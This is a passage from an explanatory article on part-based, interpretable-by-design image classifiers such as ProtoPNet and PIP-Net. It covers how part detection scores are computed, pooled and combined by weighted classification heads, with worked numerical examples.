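# Interpretable-by-design image classifiers: how detected parts are combined into a class decision

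## What is a part-based classifier, and why build its explanation into it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, for example a bird to its species or a car to its model. The most accurate ones are deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of arithmetic with millions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a photograph was assigned to a given class. A part-based classifier is a deep network that, near its end, reduces the photograph to a list of scores. Each score measures how strongly one learned part, such as a striped wing, is present, and a simple rule computes the class from the scores alone. The scores and the rule serve as the explanation. Because the model also uses them to make its decision, researchers call it interpretable by design. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate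 procedure applied to a finished model.

### One photograph, three stages

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow to introduce ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network that most later designs build on.

The photograph, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, first goes through the backbone, an image network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs). The backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. Each vector is called a latent patch and represents one region of the photograph in a code learned during training.

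In the second stage, the network compares the latent patches with learned reference vectors of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten of these per class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. For each reference vector, the network computes 49 similarity scores, one per cell of the grid, and keeps only the highest (max pooling). This detection score measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the image. In the sparrow example, the reference vector for the head of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954, and the one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar bird, scores 1.447.

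The third stage is the classification head. For each species it multiplies every detection score by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is the species' logit, a raw score that can take any value and that means something only beside the logits of the other species. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which gives class $k$ with logit $v_k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

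With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax yields probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the products summed in each logit are enough to explain why one species scored higher than another. Chen and colleagues liken this breakdown to a scoring sheet. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, their sheet lists a head that matches a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, a wing that matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392, and so on down to the total.

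People label each training photograph with its species, but nobody marks where the head is or says that heads matter. During training, the network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct species (about 0.4 for a probability of 0.67, about 2.4 for 0.09). Training adjusts the numbers in the backbone and the reference vectors a little in whatever direction lowers the average penalty. Chen and colleagues add further terms to the penalty to shape the parts, but these too need only the species names. In their main bird experiments, they also cropped every photograph to a box around the bird that comes with the data. A part exists in such a network because it helped to lower the penalty during training, and a person might not recognize it as a part. Some of the reference vectors in ProtoPNet turned out to match mainly patches of background.

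### The argument against explaining afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building the explanation into a classifier instead of training the most accurate network available and explaining it later. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also helped design ProtoPNet.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first model's behavior. If it reproduced all of that behavior, it would be a readable version of the original and could replace it. So if people still need the original, the explanation must differ from it in some cases. In her view, even a few such cases do disproportionate damage. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who has one particular explanation cannot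 tell whether it is among the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

Two models can also make similar predictions for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and criminal record both correlate with race in the data she worked with, so a second model could match the predictions quite well by using race, even though race was not an input to the first.

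For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the network. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A saliency map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network did with them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, had raised a related worry about activation maximization, a technique that searches for the image to which a network responds most strongly. The raw images tend to be gray and unreadable, so researchers make the search favor natural-looking ones, and the result mixes what the network computes with what the researchers added.

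Rudin therefore concludes that a model's form should be constrained so that the model provides its own explanation. She grants that no single definition of interpretability fits every field. For images, she draws on how experts explain a hard identification to each other, by pointing at parts and saying what each part resembles. A network that scores parts and adds up the scores gives the same kind of explanation, which is necessarily faithful to the scores because it consists of them.

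The first premise holds for explanations that are substitute models, but not for every post-hoc explanation. "Covering the beak changes the answer" can be true of a network while leaving out nearly everything else about it, and a saliency map is closer to that kind of statement than to a substitute model. The objection to such explanations has to be that they are incomplete. Rudin makes this objection with her husky example, but it also applies to part-based networks.

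The standard reply to Rudin is that the scoring sheet can show that a patch of the photograph is close to a stored reference vector, but not why. The closeness is a distance between two vectors in a space created by the backbone, which is as opaque as any other deep network. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, propose a new network of this family, yet they call it misleading to describe such deep networks as interpretable. They accept "partially interpretable" at best, and only if the classification head is well designed. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on such models, point out that a match between a patch and a stored part leaves open whether the shape, the color or the texture produced it. The viewer gets a second picture that a saliency map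 would not provide, but still has to guess how the two pictures are alike.

Rudin's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one she draws, though not a trivial one. In the last stage of a part-based classifier, the explanation is the computation itself rather than an approximation of it. Only experiments can establish whether the pictures that accompany the scores show what the scores measured.

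Even a stage whose computation is fully visible may be hard to interpret. *No silver bullet* argues this for decision trees and decision lists, which have no backbone. People can find correct explanations by inspecting these models, but the explanations may contain arbitrarily many redundant features, and removing them takes a separate computation. A head that adds up 2,000 weighted scores seems likely to have the same problem. Another objection is that doctors owe their patients whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque, a view that *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites from Watson and colleagues. This objection applies only where the interpretable model performs worse, and Rudin denies that it generally does. She reports that her group's prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

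### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Irving Biederman's theory of recognition-by-components proposes that people recognize a complex object by breaking it down into generic parts and matching the resulting description against one for each kind of object. In 2019, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues modeled a neural network on this theory in *Classification-by-Components*. They illustrate the idea with the handwritten digit 1. A vertical bar is evidence for a 1 and any curved stroke is evidence against it, while the serif at the top and the stroke at the bottom don't matter because only some people write them. The network takes its method of reasoning from the theory but learns what the parts look like during training.

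In engineering, part-based classifiers descend from learning vector quantization. This method stores one or more typical examples of each class as points in the same space as the inputs, and gives a new input the class of the nearest stored point. Saralajew and colleagues consider such models truly interpretable because the stored points are images (or convert easily into images), the distance is a simple formula, and the nearest point determines the class. They also note that the models are less accurate than deep networks and grow very large. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 numbers, so storing one example for each of the thousand classes in ImageNet takes about 150 million, compared with 26 million for ResNet50, a standard deep network.

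Bag-of-visual-words methods, which were common before deep learning took over, used patches instead of whole images. They too learned a set of typical image parts and compared new pictures with them. But as Chen and colleagues point out, these methods extracted features with a fixed procedure and learned the "words" separately from the final classifier, so classification errors could not be used to improve the parts. Carloni (2025) adds in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* that hand-designed features for medical images require much expert labor and often miss the high-level concepts a radiologist would use. Deep networks removed that labor by learning features from the pixels, but they lost the readability of the earlier methods.

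Li and colleagues built a network that classifies handwritten digits by comparing them with learned prototypes. An encoder compresses a 28 by 28 pixel image into a code $z$ of 40 numbers. The network then computes the squared distance $\|z - p_j\|^2$ from this code to each of 15 prototypes $p_j$, each representing a whole image. A table of weights turns the 15 distances into ten logits, which softmax converts into probabilities. Because the network measures distance rather than similarity, the important weights are negative. Three of the prototypes look like a 6, and their weights for the class 6 are about −11 each. An image of a 6 lies close to them, so they subtract little from the logit for 6. Its distance to the prototype that looks like a 0 is large, and multiplying that distance by −25.66 nearly rules out 0. In the paper's worked example, the network gives an image of a 6 a 99.99% probability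 of being a 6.

The network also has a decoder, which turns a code back into a picture so that people can see the prototypes. Two extra terms in the training penalty keep these pictures realistic. The first pulls every prototype toward the code of some training image, and the second pulls the code of every training image toward some prototype. When Li and colleagues trained the network on rendered images of cars without the first term, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real cars. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the prototype network reached 99.22% accuracy, against 99.23% for a plain network of similar size.

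One of the 15 prototypes looks like a 2 when decoded, but its strongest negative weights are for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14), and its weight for 2 is only −2.69. Li and colleagues describe it as shared by the three digits. Someone who saw only the picture would have misjudged its role, and later classifiers of this kind carry the same risk. Li and colleagues claim only that their model lets people "partially trace the path of classification".

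According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when the training images are natural photographs. They removed it, made the prototypes represent parts of images instead of whole images, and tied each prototype to a latent patch of a training photograph, so that a piece of that photograph can be used to show the prototype.

### Prototypes, components and named concepts

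Designers of these networks disagree about what a "part" should be. In ProtoPNet, it is a prototype, a learned reference vector that belongs to one class. The network has separate prototypes for the heads of the clay-colored sparrow and the Brewer's sparrow, even if the two heads are nearly alike. In classification-by-components, it is a component, a learned reference pattern that any class can use. Each class has its own rule for whether a given component, such as a curved stroke, should be present. In some later networks, classes share parts that are still called prototypes.

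Prototypes and components don't come with names. The network shows a picture, and the viewer interprets it as "hooked beak" or "dark feathers", perhaps wrongly. Elhadri and colleagues find this problem even in recent designs whose parts agree well with human intuition. Concept bottleneck models address it by first predicting attributes that people have chosen and named, such as the color of a wing, and then predicting the class from those attributes alone. This fixes the meaning of each score in advance, at least in principle, but someone has to list the attributes and usually label training images with them.

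Most comparisons between these classifiers use three collections of photographs: CUB, with 200 species of birds; CARS, with 196 models of car; and PETS, with 37 breeds of cat and dog. Within each collection, nearly all the classes have the same parts. Every bird has a beak and every car has headlights, so the decision depends on the kind of beak or headlight. Human experts point at parts when making such distinctions, and the task suits part-based classifiers well. Elhadri and colleagues report that researchers have explored part-based models far less outside this kind of fine-grained recognition.

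## How does the network decide that a part is present?

To detect a part, the network compares a reference vector with every latent patch in the grid and reduces the results to one detection score. The score's meaning depends on how the network measures a match and how it reduces the results. The source of the reference vector determines what a reader can look at to interpret the score.

### Turning closeness into a score

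ProtoPNet starts from the Euclidean distance $d$ between a latent patch and a prototype (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries) and converts it into the score

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The score sinks toward 0 as the distance grows. It peaks at $\log(1/\epsilon)$ when the patch and the prototype coincide. The woodpecker's head that scored 6.499 implies an $\epsilon$ below about 0.0015. The table assumes 0.0001 and sets the result beside an exponential function, the main alternative, with two different settings.

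| Distance $d$ | ProtoPNet's score | $e^{-d}$ | $e^{-d/0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

ProtoPNet's function gives much higher scores to very close matches. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0 doubles the score, whereas $e^{-d}$ rises by only a tenth. Over most of the range between 0.02 and 0.3, each halving of the distance adds about 1.4 points. Inverting the formula shows that the clay-colored sparrow's head, which scored 3.954, was about 0.14 from its prototype, and that the score of 1.447 for the Brewer's sparrow prototype corresponds to a distance of about 0.55. The maximum score depends on $\epsilon$ and would be 13.8 if $\epsilon$ were one millionth, so a reader can't judge from a score of 3.954 alone whether the match is good.

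The exponential $e^{-d/\sigma}$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only for a perfect match. Classification-by-components needs this scale because it also uses the probability that a component is missing, which is one minus the detection probability. In 2019, Saralajew and colleagues suggested an exponential of the squared distance. The revised 2025 network, presented in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network*, can learn a separate $\sigma$, called the temperature, for each component. As the last column of the table shows, when $\sigma$ is small, the score is practically zero except very close to the component. Moving the component slightly then has almost no effect on the score, so training can't determine which way to move it. Saralajew and colleagues report that temperatures sometimes shrank until components stopped learning. The same thing happened when they put exponentials on top of a deep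 backbone, and they could not train such networks reliably.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors instead of the distance:

$$\cos(z,w)=\frac{z\cdot w}{\|z\|\,\|w\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For their 2019 experiments, Saralajew and colleagues set negative values to zero, which gives a detection probability between 0 and 1. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. If every number in one patch's vector is twice the corresponding number in another's, both patches get the same score, so a detection probability of 1 means that the compared vectors have the same proportions, but not necessarily the same length. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) compares several formulations, including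 one it proposes, and reports better performance with angles, and with prototypes modeled as probability distributions, than with ordinary distances.

### Parts that compete for a patch

With all the functions so far, the score of one part does not depend on any other part. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) deliberately makes the scores depend on each other. Its backbone outputs one number per part at each location (768 with a ConvNeXt backbone and 2,048 with a ResNet). The network then applies softmax, as ProtoPNet does to its logits, but across the parts and separately at each location, so the scores for one patch add up to 1. Nauta and colleagues interpret each score as the probability that the patch belongs to that part, and they want every patch to belong to exactly one part.

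If three parts have raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 at some location, the first part scores 0.67. If the second number rises to 2, the first part's score drops to 0.47, even though the patch matches that part as well as before. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) treats the scores at each patch as shares of a total of 1, so if one part scores 0.9, no other part can score above 0.1 there. The score therefore measures whether the patch resembles this part *more than the other parts on the list*. If training produced two nearly identical beak parts, a clear beak could give each of them a score of only about 0.5.

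Nauta and colleagues chose not to divide the final vector of scores by its length, because one part's score would then change the others. They cite earlier findings that a network can mistake a monkey for a human when a guitar covers part of the monkey. Their softmax still makes the scores within each patch depend on each other, but not on scores in other patches.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same softmax across parts but then divides the list of scores by its vector length, so a clear match in one corner of the photograph lowers the normalized scores for parts found in other corners. Under the softmax, two parts with equal raw scores can split a patch evenly. Competition between parts only discourages such ties, so Carretero and colleagues overstate its effect when they argue that a location cannot support several parts at once.

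Designers can raise the best-matching part's score by multiplying the similarities by a constant greater than 1 before applying softmax. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) does this with cosine similarities. If two parts have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with a patch, multiplying by 10 gives them scores of 0.73 and 0.27, while multiplying by 100 gives the first part more than 0.9999. A part can therefore score close to 1 even when another part is almost as similar to the patch.

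The deep version of the revised classification-by-components network also uses PIP-Net's softmax scores, because Saralajew and colleagues kept PIP-Net's backbone and replaced only its classification head. Their own definition requires a detection probability of exactly 1 when the input equals the component, but a softmax score can only come close to 1, and it may be far lower if several components are alike.

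### Reducing the grid to one number

The network now has a score for each part in each cell. Max pooling keeps only the highest score for each part, so a head counts equally whether it is at the top left of the photograph or in the middle. This suits bird photographs, because the bird may face either way and sit anywhere in the frame.

The list of scores does not include the position of each best match, so the classification head cannot use it. OPAL records these positions, but only to show the reader where each part was found. The list also does not show whether a part occurs once or five times. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-Net may be unsuitable when two classes differ only in the number of occurrences. Nor does the list show how the parts are arranged. It would be the same for a bird with its head above its wing and one with its head below its tail, provided each part matched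 equally well.

In practice, the scores may still contain some information about how the parts are arranged. Each latent patch nominally represents one square of the photograph, 32 pixels wide in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid and 8 pixels wide in PIP-Net's 28 by 28 grid. But Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that the deeper layers of a network often draw on the entire image. The score for a head may then depend partly on what is below it, and the list would not show this.

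The 2019 classification-by-components paper includes a variant that keeps the grid. The network applies its decision rule separately at every position $i$, which gives a class probability $p_{c,i}$ for each class $c$, and then takes a weighted average:

$$p_c=\sum_i \alpha_{c,i}\,p_{c,i},\qquad \sum_i\alpha_{c,i}=1.$$

The weight $\alpha_{c,i}$ measures how much position $i$ matters for class $c$. Saralajew and colleagues tested these weights on MNIST with eight components, each a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and a 7 by 7 grid of positions. They fixed all the weights at 1/49 in one network and learned them in the other. Both networks classified about 97.3% of the test digits correctly, but their descriptions of a digit were very different.

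With equal weights, the network learned the whole shape. When Saralajew and colleagues drew its components at their expected positions, recognizable digits appeared. But equal weights also force every position to count, so the network cannot ignore the optional serif of a 1. With learned weights, the network checked only a few spots. Its evidence for a 4 was a corner on the left and the absence of strokes at the top and bottom. Its evidence for a 9 was similar, except that the top stroke had to be present. Saralajew and colleagues then tried to fool this network with a slightly altered image of a 4. Brightening a few pixels near the top changed a single detection, and the image then fitted both the 4 and the 9. Keeping the positions did not by itself lead to a description that a person would give, because the network with learned weights used as little of the digit as it needed.

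MNIST digits are centered and upright, so fixed positions are meaningful. In ImageNet, a dog can be anywhere in the picture, so Saralajew and colleagues used max pooling, as did most later designers. The 2025 revision still lists integrating spatial knowledge as an open problem.

### Prototypes cut from training photographs

To interpret a detection score, a reader also needs to see what the network compared the patch with. ProtoPNet makes this possible by replacing each prototype with a copy of a real latent patch. This only works if the prototypes are already close to real patches, so Chen and colleagues add two terms to the training penalty to move them closer.

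The cluster term looks at each of the $n$ training photographs $x_i$ and takes the smallest squared distance between any of its latent patches and any prototype of its own class $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j\ \text{of class}\ y_i}\;\min_{z\ \text{in}\ x_i}\|z-p_j\|^2.$$

Lowering this term draws patches and prototypes of the same species together. Only the single closest pair in each photograph counts, so a photograph of a bird with a hidden wing doesn't have to match the wing prototype. The separation term is the same expression for prototypes of all the other classes, with a minus sign in front:

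$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j\ \text{not of class}\ y_i}\;\min_{z\ \text{in}\ x_i}\|z-p_j\|^2.$$

Because of the minus sign, training lowers the penalty by pushing the patches of a photograph away from other species' prototypes. This discourages prototypes for features that several species share. If a sparrow prototype stood for "small beak", it would match many other birds, and the separation term would rise. Classification-by-components has no such term, so its components can represent shared features.

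After this phase of training, ProtoPNet projects the prototypes, replacing each with the nearest latent patch from any training photograph of the same class. CUB has about 30 original training photographs per species, with 49 patches each, so each prototype has roughly 1,500 candidates. From then on, the prototype is the code of a particular patch in a particular photograph. To display it, Chen and colleagues enlarge its map of similarity scores to the size of that photograph and draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels with the top 5% of scores. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, equal in area to a square 50 pixels wide.

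Projection moves the prototypes after the network has learned to use them where they were, and this could change its predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for photographs the network classified correctly beforehand. It assumes that

- the patch closest to each prototype stays the closest after the move;
- every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$;
- the classification head gives a weight of 1 to a class's own prototypes and 0 to all others;
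- no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the photograph's closest patch, and the prototypes of the correct class have a patch nearby to begin with.

A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 makes the last condition precise. For $\delta=0.5$, the closest patch must lie within about 0.71 of each prototype of the correct class, and projection may move that prototype by at most 22% of its distance from the patch. For prototypes of other classes, the limit is about 18%, minus a small correction for $\epsilon$. Under these assumptions, the logit of the correct class falls by at most

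$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and no other logit rises by more than that. If the correct class was ahead by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$, the prediction stays the same.

The theorem explains why small moves do little harm, but it does not guarantee that a trained network will keep its predictions, because its conditions are hard to meet. Chen and colleagues describe it as covering examples that the network classified "with some confidence", but the required confidence is very high. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is greater than 2 for every permitted $\delta$, so with ten prototypes per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ is more than 6.9 and the correct class has to lead by more than 13.8. After softmax, the network must therefore assign the correct species over a million times the probability of the next one. The theorem also allows a prototype to move less the closer it is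 to a patch, and hardly at all if the two almost coincide, because ProtoPNet's score is so steep at short distances. Finally, the theorem assumes that the weights for other classes' prototypes are 0, but they are −0.5 when ProtoPNet first projects its prototypes.

Some designers skip projection because it lowers accuracy. According to Ma and colleagues, ProtoPFormer, an earlier version of ProtoPNet for transformers, leaves its prototypes unprojected for this reason. They suspect that those prototypes were too far from any real patch. They also object to skipping projection without a substitute, because the nearest training patch can then be arbitrarily far from the prototype, and a picture of that patch reveals little about what the network compares.

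Projection also works for prototypes made of several pieces, which are useful because a single rectangle often contains more than one feature and birds change shape as they move. According to Ma and colleagues, Deformable ProtoPNet divides a prototype into smaller pieces that can shift to follow the bird's pose, but the pieces of one prototype often land on unrelated features. Their own network, ProtoViT, uses a vision transformer as its backbone. The transformer cuts the photograph into squares and repeatedly exchanges information among all of them. Each prototype has up to four pieces. The network first matches the piece and square that fit best, removes both, and looks for the next match close to the last one. It then adds up the cosines, which gives a total between −4 and 4. If training has discarded some pieces, the network rescales the sum to the same range. An extra penalty keeps the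 pieces of a prototype similar to one another. Since each latent patch corresponds to one square of the photograph, a reader sees up to four exact squares instead of a rectangle around an enlarged map.

### Components learned as images

In 2019, Saralajew and colleagues made the reference visible without tying it to a training photograph. They defined each component as a small image whose pixels are learned along with the rest of the network. The network passes the component and the input through the same backbone and compares the outputs. A reader can look at the component directly, without a decoder or a search for a similar patch.

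Saralajew and colleagues did nothing to make these images look realistic, but on MNIST they came out readable. With ten full-size components for the ten digits, training turned nearly every component into a typical digit. The 7 by 7 patches became strokes, arcs and line endings. Each image shows exactly what the network compares with the input, but the network compares them only after both have passed through the backbone. If the backbone gives the same output for a component and an input that look different, the component will count as perfectly detected.

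The method also takes a lot of computation, because every component has to go through the backbone during training and large components have many pixels to learn. Saralajew and colleagues dropped it for ImageNet and defined 5,000 components directly in the space of latent patches. Each component is a 2 by 2 block of 2,048-number vectors, and they started the components from the centers of five images per class. To show a component, they searched the training images for the area with the highest detection probability and cropped it. The crop is the component's best match, not the component itself, so Ma and colleagues' objection applies here too.

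### Parts that exist only as weights

In PIP-Net, each part is one output channel of the backbone. The model stores no patches, so the nearest thing to a prototype is the filter weights that produce the channel. People cannot interpret these weights directly, so Nauta and colleagues show the ten training patches on which the channel scores highest, and the reader has to work out what the patches have in common.

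This works only if they have something in common, and class labels alone don't ensure it. Nauta and colleagues give the example of clip art in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network trained to predict the mood could use one part for both the sun and the dog, since both are evidence for the same class. It would predict the mood correctly, but the part would make no sense to a person.

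They therefore train the parts before the network sees any class labels. Each photograph is altered in two ways that a person would still regard as the same view, for example by changing its colors. The network should then assign corresponding patches of the two versions to the same part. If $s'_{h,w}$ and $s''_{h,w}$ are the lists of softmax scores for the two versions of a patch, the alignment penalty over a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells is

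$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(s'_{h,w}\cdot s''_{h,w}\big).$$

If both versions give a score of 1 to the same part, the product is 1 and the penalty is 0. If both split the score evenly between the same two parts, the product is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69, even though the two lists are identical. The penalty therefore pushes the network to concentrate the score on one part, as well as to score both versions alike.

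The network could satisfy this penalty by assigning every patch of every photograph to one part. A second penalty prevents that by requiring each part to appear somewhere in every batch of training images. It adds up a part's detection scores over the batch and passes the sum through the tanh function, which levels off quickly. A sum of 1 gives 0.76, and a sum of 2 gives 0.96. Further appearances barely reduce the penalty, so a part for sky can be common and a part for red beaks rare. After ten rounds of this pretraining, Nauta and colleagues add the class labels and train the whole network for another 60 rounds.

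Using the body-part locations that come with CUB, they measured purity, which is how often a prototype's ten best patches contained the same body part. On training photographs, purity was 0.63 for PIP-Net and 0.44 for ProtoPNet, both with ResNet backbones. PIP-Net reached 0.92 with ConvNeXt, so much of that score comes from the backbone. Pretraining alone was not sufficient. Before class labels were introduced, purity was 0.61 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet.

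*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that alignment removes the need for projection. Janusz and colleagues disagree, because PIP-Net's parts may not correspond to anything in a real training image. Both are partly right. High purity shows that the ten best patches belong together, which a reader needs to name the part. But a channel can score some patterns higher than others even if none of them is a match, and the ten patches don't show what an ideal match would look like.

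ProtoQuant again uses reference vectors that stay close to the data. Janusz and colleagues keep a trained backbone fixed and learn a codebook, a list of reference vectors with roughly ten entries per class as a rule of thumb. Training matches each latent patch to the entry with the highest cosine similarity and moves each entry toward the patches matched to it. This step does not use class labels. After the codebook is finished, they train a classification head on the detection scores. An entry that minimizes the squared distance to its patches is their average, so it lies among real patches but need not equal any of them. The reader can inspect the patches matched to an entry, whereas ProtoPNet provides the single patch that the prototype equals.

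OPAL goes furthest in the other direction, because its prototypes contain no information about images. Other networks have to learn the prototypes and the space around them at the same time, which Carretero and colleagues consider a difficulty. They therefore fix the prototypes in advance as the axes of a coordinate system, with a few for each class. With three per class, 200 bird species need 600 axes. The first prototype is (1, 0, 0, …), the second is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on, so all are at right angles to one another. Training changes only the backbone and a layer that produces one channel per axis. The network needs no projection and no cluster or separation terms.

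A picture of such an axis would be meaningless. OPAL's explanation instead marks the places in the new photograph where the predicted class's channels scored highest. This shows the reader where the evidence was but gives no stored example to compare it with. To find out what an axis stands for, the reader has to look at many photographs. Carretero and colleagues report that the axes of a class come to represent distinct parts, which would support interpreting them this way, but their evidence is example pictures.

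## How does a weighted sum of part scores choose the class?

The commonest classification head is a weighted sum like ProtoPNet's. If part $j$ has the detection score $s_j$ and class $k$ gives it the weight $w_{k,j}$, the logit of the class is

$$v_k=\sum_j w_{k,j}\,s_j,$$

and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The weights stay the same for every photograph, so they form a table with one row per class and one column per part. For ProtoPNet's 200 bird species and 2,000 prototypes, the table holds 400,000 numbers. Later designs differ mainly in who or what fills it in.

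### ProtoPNet's head

Chen and colleagues first set the weights by hand, giving each prototype a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for each of the other 199. They keep these weights fixed while they train the backbone and the prototypes.

A world with only two woodpeckers, and two prototypes for each, is enough to show the arithmetic. For the red-bellied woodpecker, take the scores from Chen and colleagues' example, 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. Suppose that the same photograph scores 2 and 1.5 on the prototypes of the other species (these two numbers are invented). The logits are

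$$v_{\text{red-bellied}}=6.499+4.392-0.5\,(2+1.5)=9.14,$$
$$v_{\text{other}}=2+1.5-0.5\,(6.499+4.392)=-1.95.$$

Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 11.09, and gives the red-bellied woodpecker a probability of 0.99998.

The negative weights contribute less to this result than they seem to. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the scores of a species' own prototypes and $T$ the sum over all prototypes. With ProtoPNet's starting weights,

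$$v_k=S_k-\tfrac12\,(T-S_k)=\tfrac32\,S_k-\tfrac12\,T.$$

The last term is the same for every species, so it cancels out in softmax. The starting head therefore ranks the species by the sum of their own part scores, as it would if the −0.5 weights were 0. Those weights only make the gaps between species 1.5 times as large. Without them, the gap in the example would be 7.39 and the probability 0.9994.

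Chen and colleagues justify the negative weights by their effect on training. If a patch of a sparrow image comes too close to another species' prototype, the predicted probability of the sparrow's class falls, and the network learns to keep the patch and the prototype apart. The probability would also fall with weights of 0, because the close match would raise the other species' logit, but negative weights make it fall further.

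After projecting the prototypes onto training patches, Chen and colleagues freeze everything except the weights and fit those to the $n$ training photographs:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda\sum_k\;\sum_{j\ \text{not of class}\ k}|w_{k,j}|.$$

The first term is the usual classification penalty. The second adds $\lambda$ for every unit of weight that a class gives to another class's prototype. Because the detection scores no longer change, each logit is a linear function of the weights and the whole expression is convex, so training can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

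The penalty on cross-class weights uses absolute values so that its slope is the same for large and small weights. Reducing a weight by 0.01 lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the weight starts at 1 or at 0.01. A cross-class weight therefore stays away from 0 only if moving it closer would increase the classification loss faster than it reduced the penalty. If the penalty used squares, its slope would flatten out near 0 and many small weights would remain. The penalty doesn't apply to the weights for a class's own prototypes, which can drift away from 1, so after the refit the network no longer ranks species by a plain sum.

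Chen and colleagues want the cross-class weights near 0 so that the model relies less on arguments of the form "this bird is species A because it does not look like species B". They report that the refit also improves accuracy. However, *Beyond $L_2$* points out that the classification head of a traditional ProtoPNet remains dense, with every prototype slightly influencing every class. Each species has 1,990 cross-class weights. If these averaged −0.005 and the scores averaged 1, they would subtract about 10 points in total, nearly as much as the 10.9 that the red-bellied woodpecker's head and wing contribute. Some of that loss would be common to all species and cancel out, but a scoring sheet that lists only a species' own ten prototypes can still leave out much of the logit.

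Vasu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained a ProtoPNet on photographs from the Curiosity rover and displayed the prototypes most similar to a given photograph. For a picture of the rover's camera calibration target, two of the top four prototypes show rocky background, with weights of −0.45 and −0.44. Vasu and colleagues interpret the background as negative evidence that guided the network to the right answer. But a negative weight on a detected part lowers the logit, so these two matches counted against the class even though they were among the four closest. Both weights are also close to their starting value of −0.5, so they may reflect that value more than anything the network learned about rocks.

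Chen and colleagues combine several ProtoPNets with different backbones by adding their logits. The result is still a weighted sum, but over more prototypes, which is a convenient property that other rules lack. Three networks together give each species 30 prototypes of its own. However, a network with generally larger logits has more influence on the total.

### Sharing parts between classes

In a model with 2,000 prototypes, many are nearly alike, and Nauta and colleagues object that explanations of this size can overwhelm a user. Chen and colleagues had already proposed pruning, which removes prototypes whose closest training patches come from several classes. Such prototypes usually match background. But pruning would also remove a prototype of a beak shape that two species share, because its closest patches would come from several classes too.

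*ProtoPShare* (2020) instead merges similar prototypes from different classes in a trained network, so that one prototype replaces the others. If two prototypes had the same score on every photograph, a single prototype with the sum of their weights could replace both without changing any logit. Real prototypes are only roughly interchangeable, so the choice of pairs matters. The paper measures similarity using the data rather than the distance between the two reference vectors, and finds matching pairs that lie far apart in the space of latent patches. It credits this measure with higher accuracy after merging, because parts of an image then more often activate prototypes assigned to the correct class.

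ProtoPool, the network in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), learns the sharing during training. All prototypes lie in a common pool. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and each slot has to select one prototype from the pool. Training works by small adjustments, which an all-or-nothing selection does not allow. Each slot therefore holds a list of adjustable numbers $q_i$, one for each prototype in the pool, and the Gumbel-Softmax function converts them into shares:

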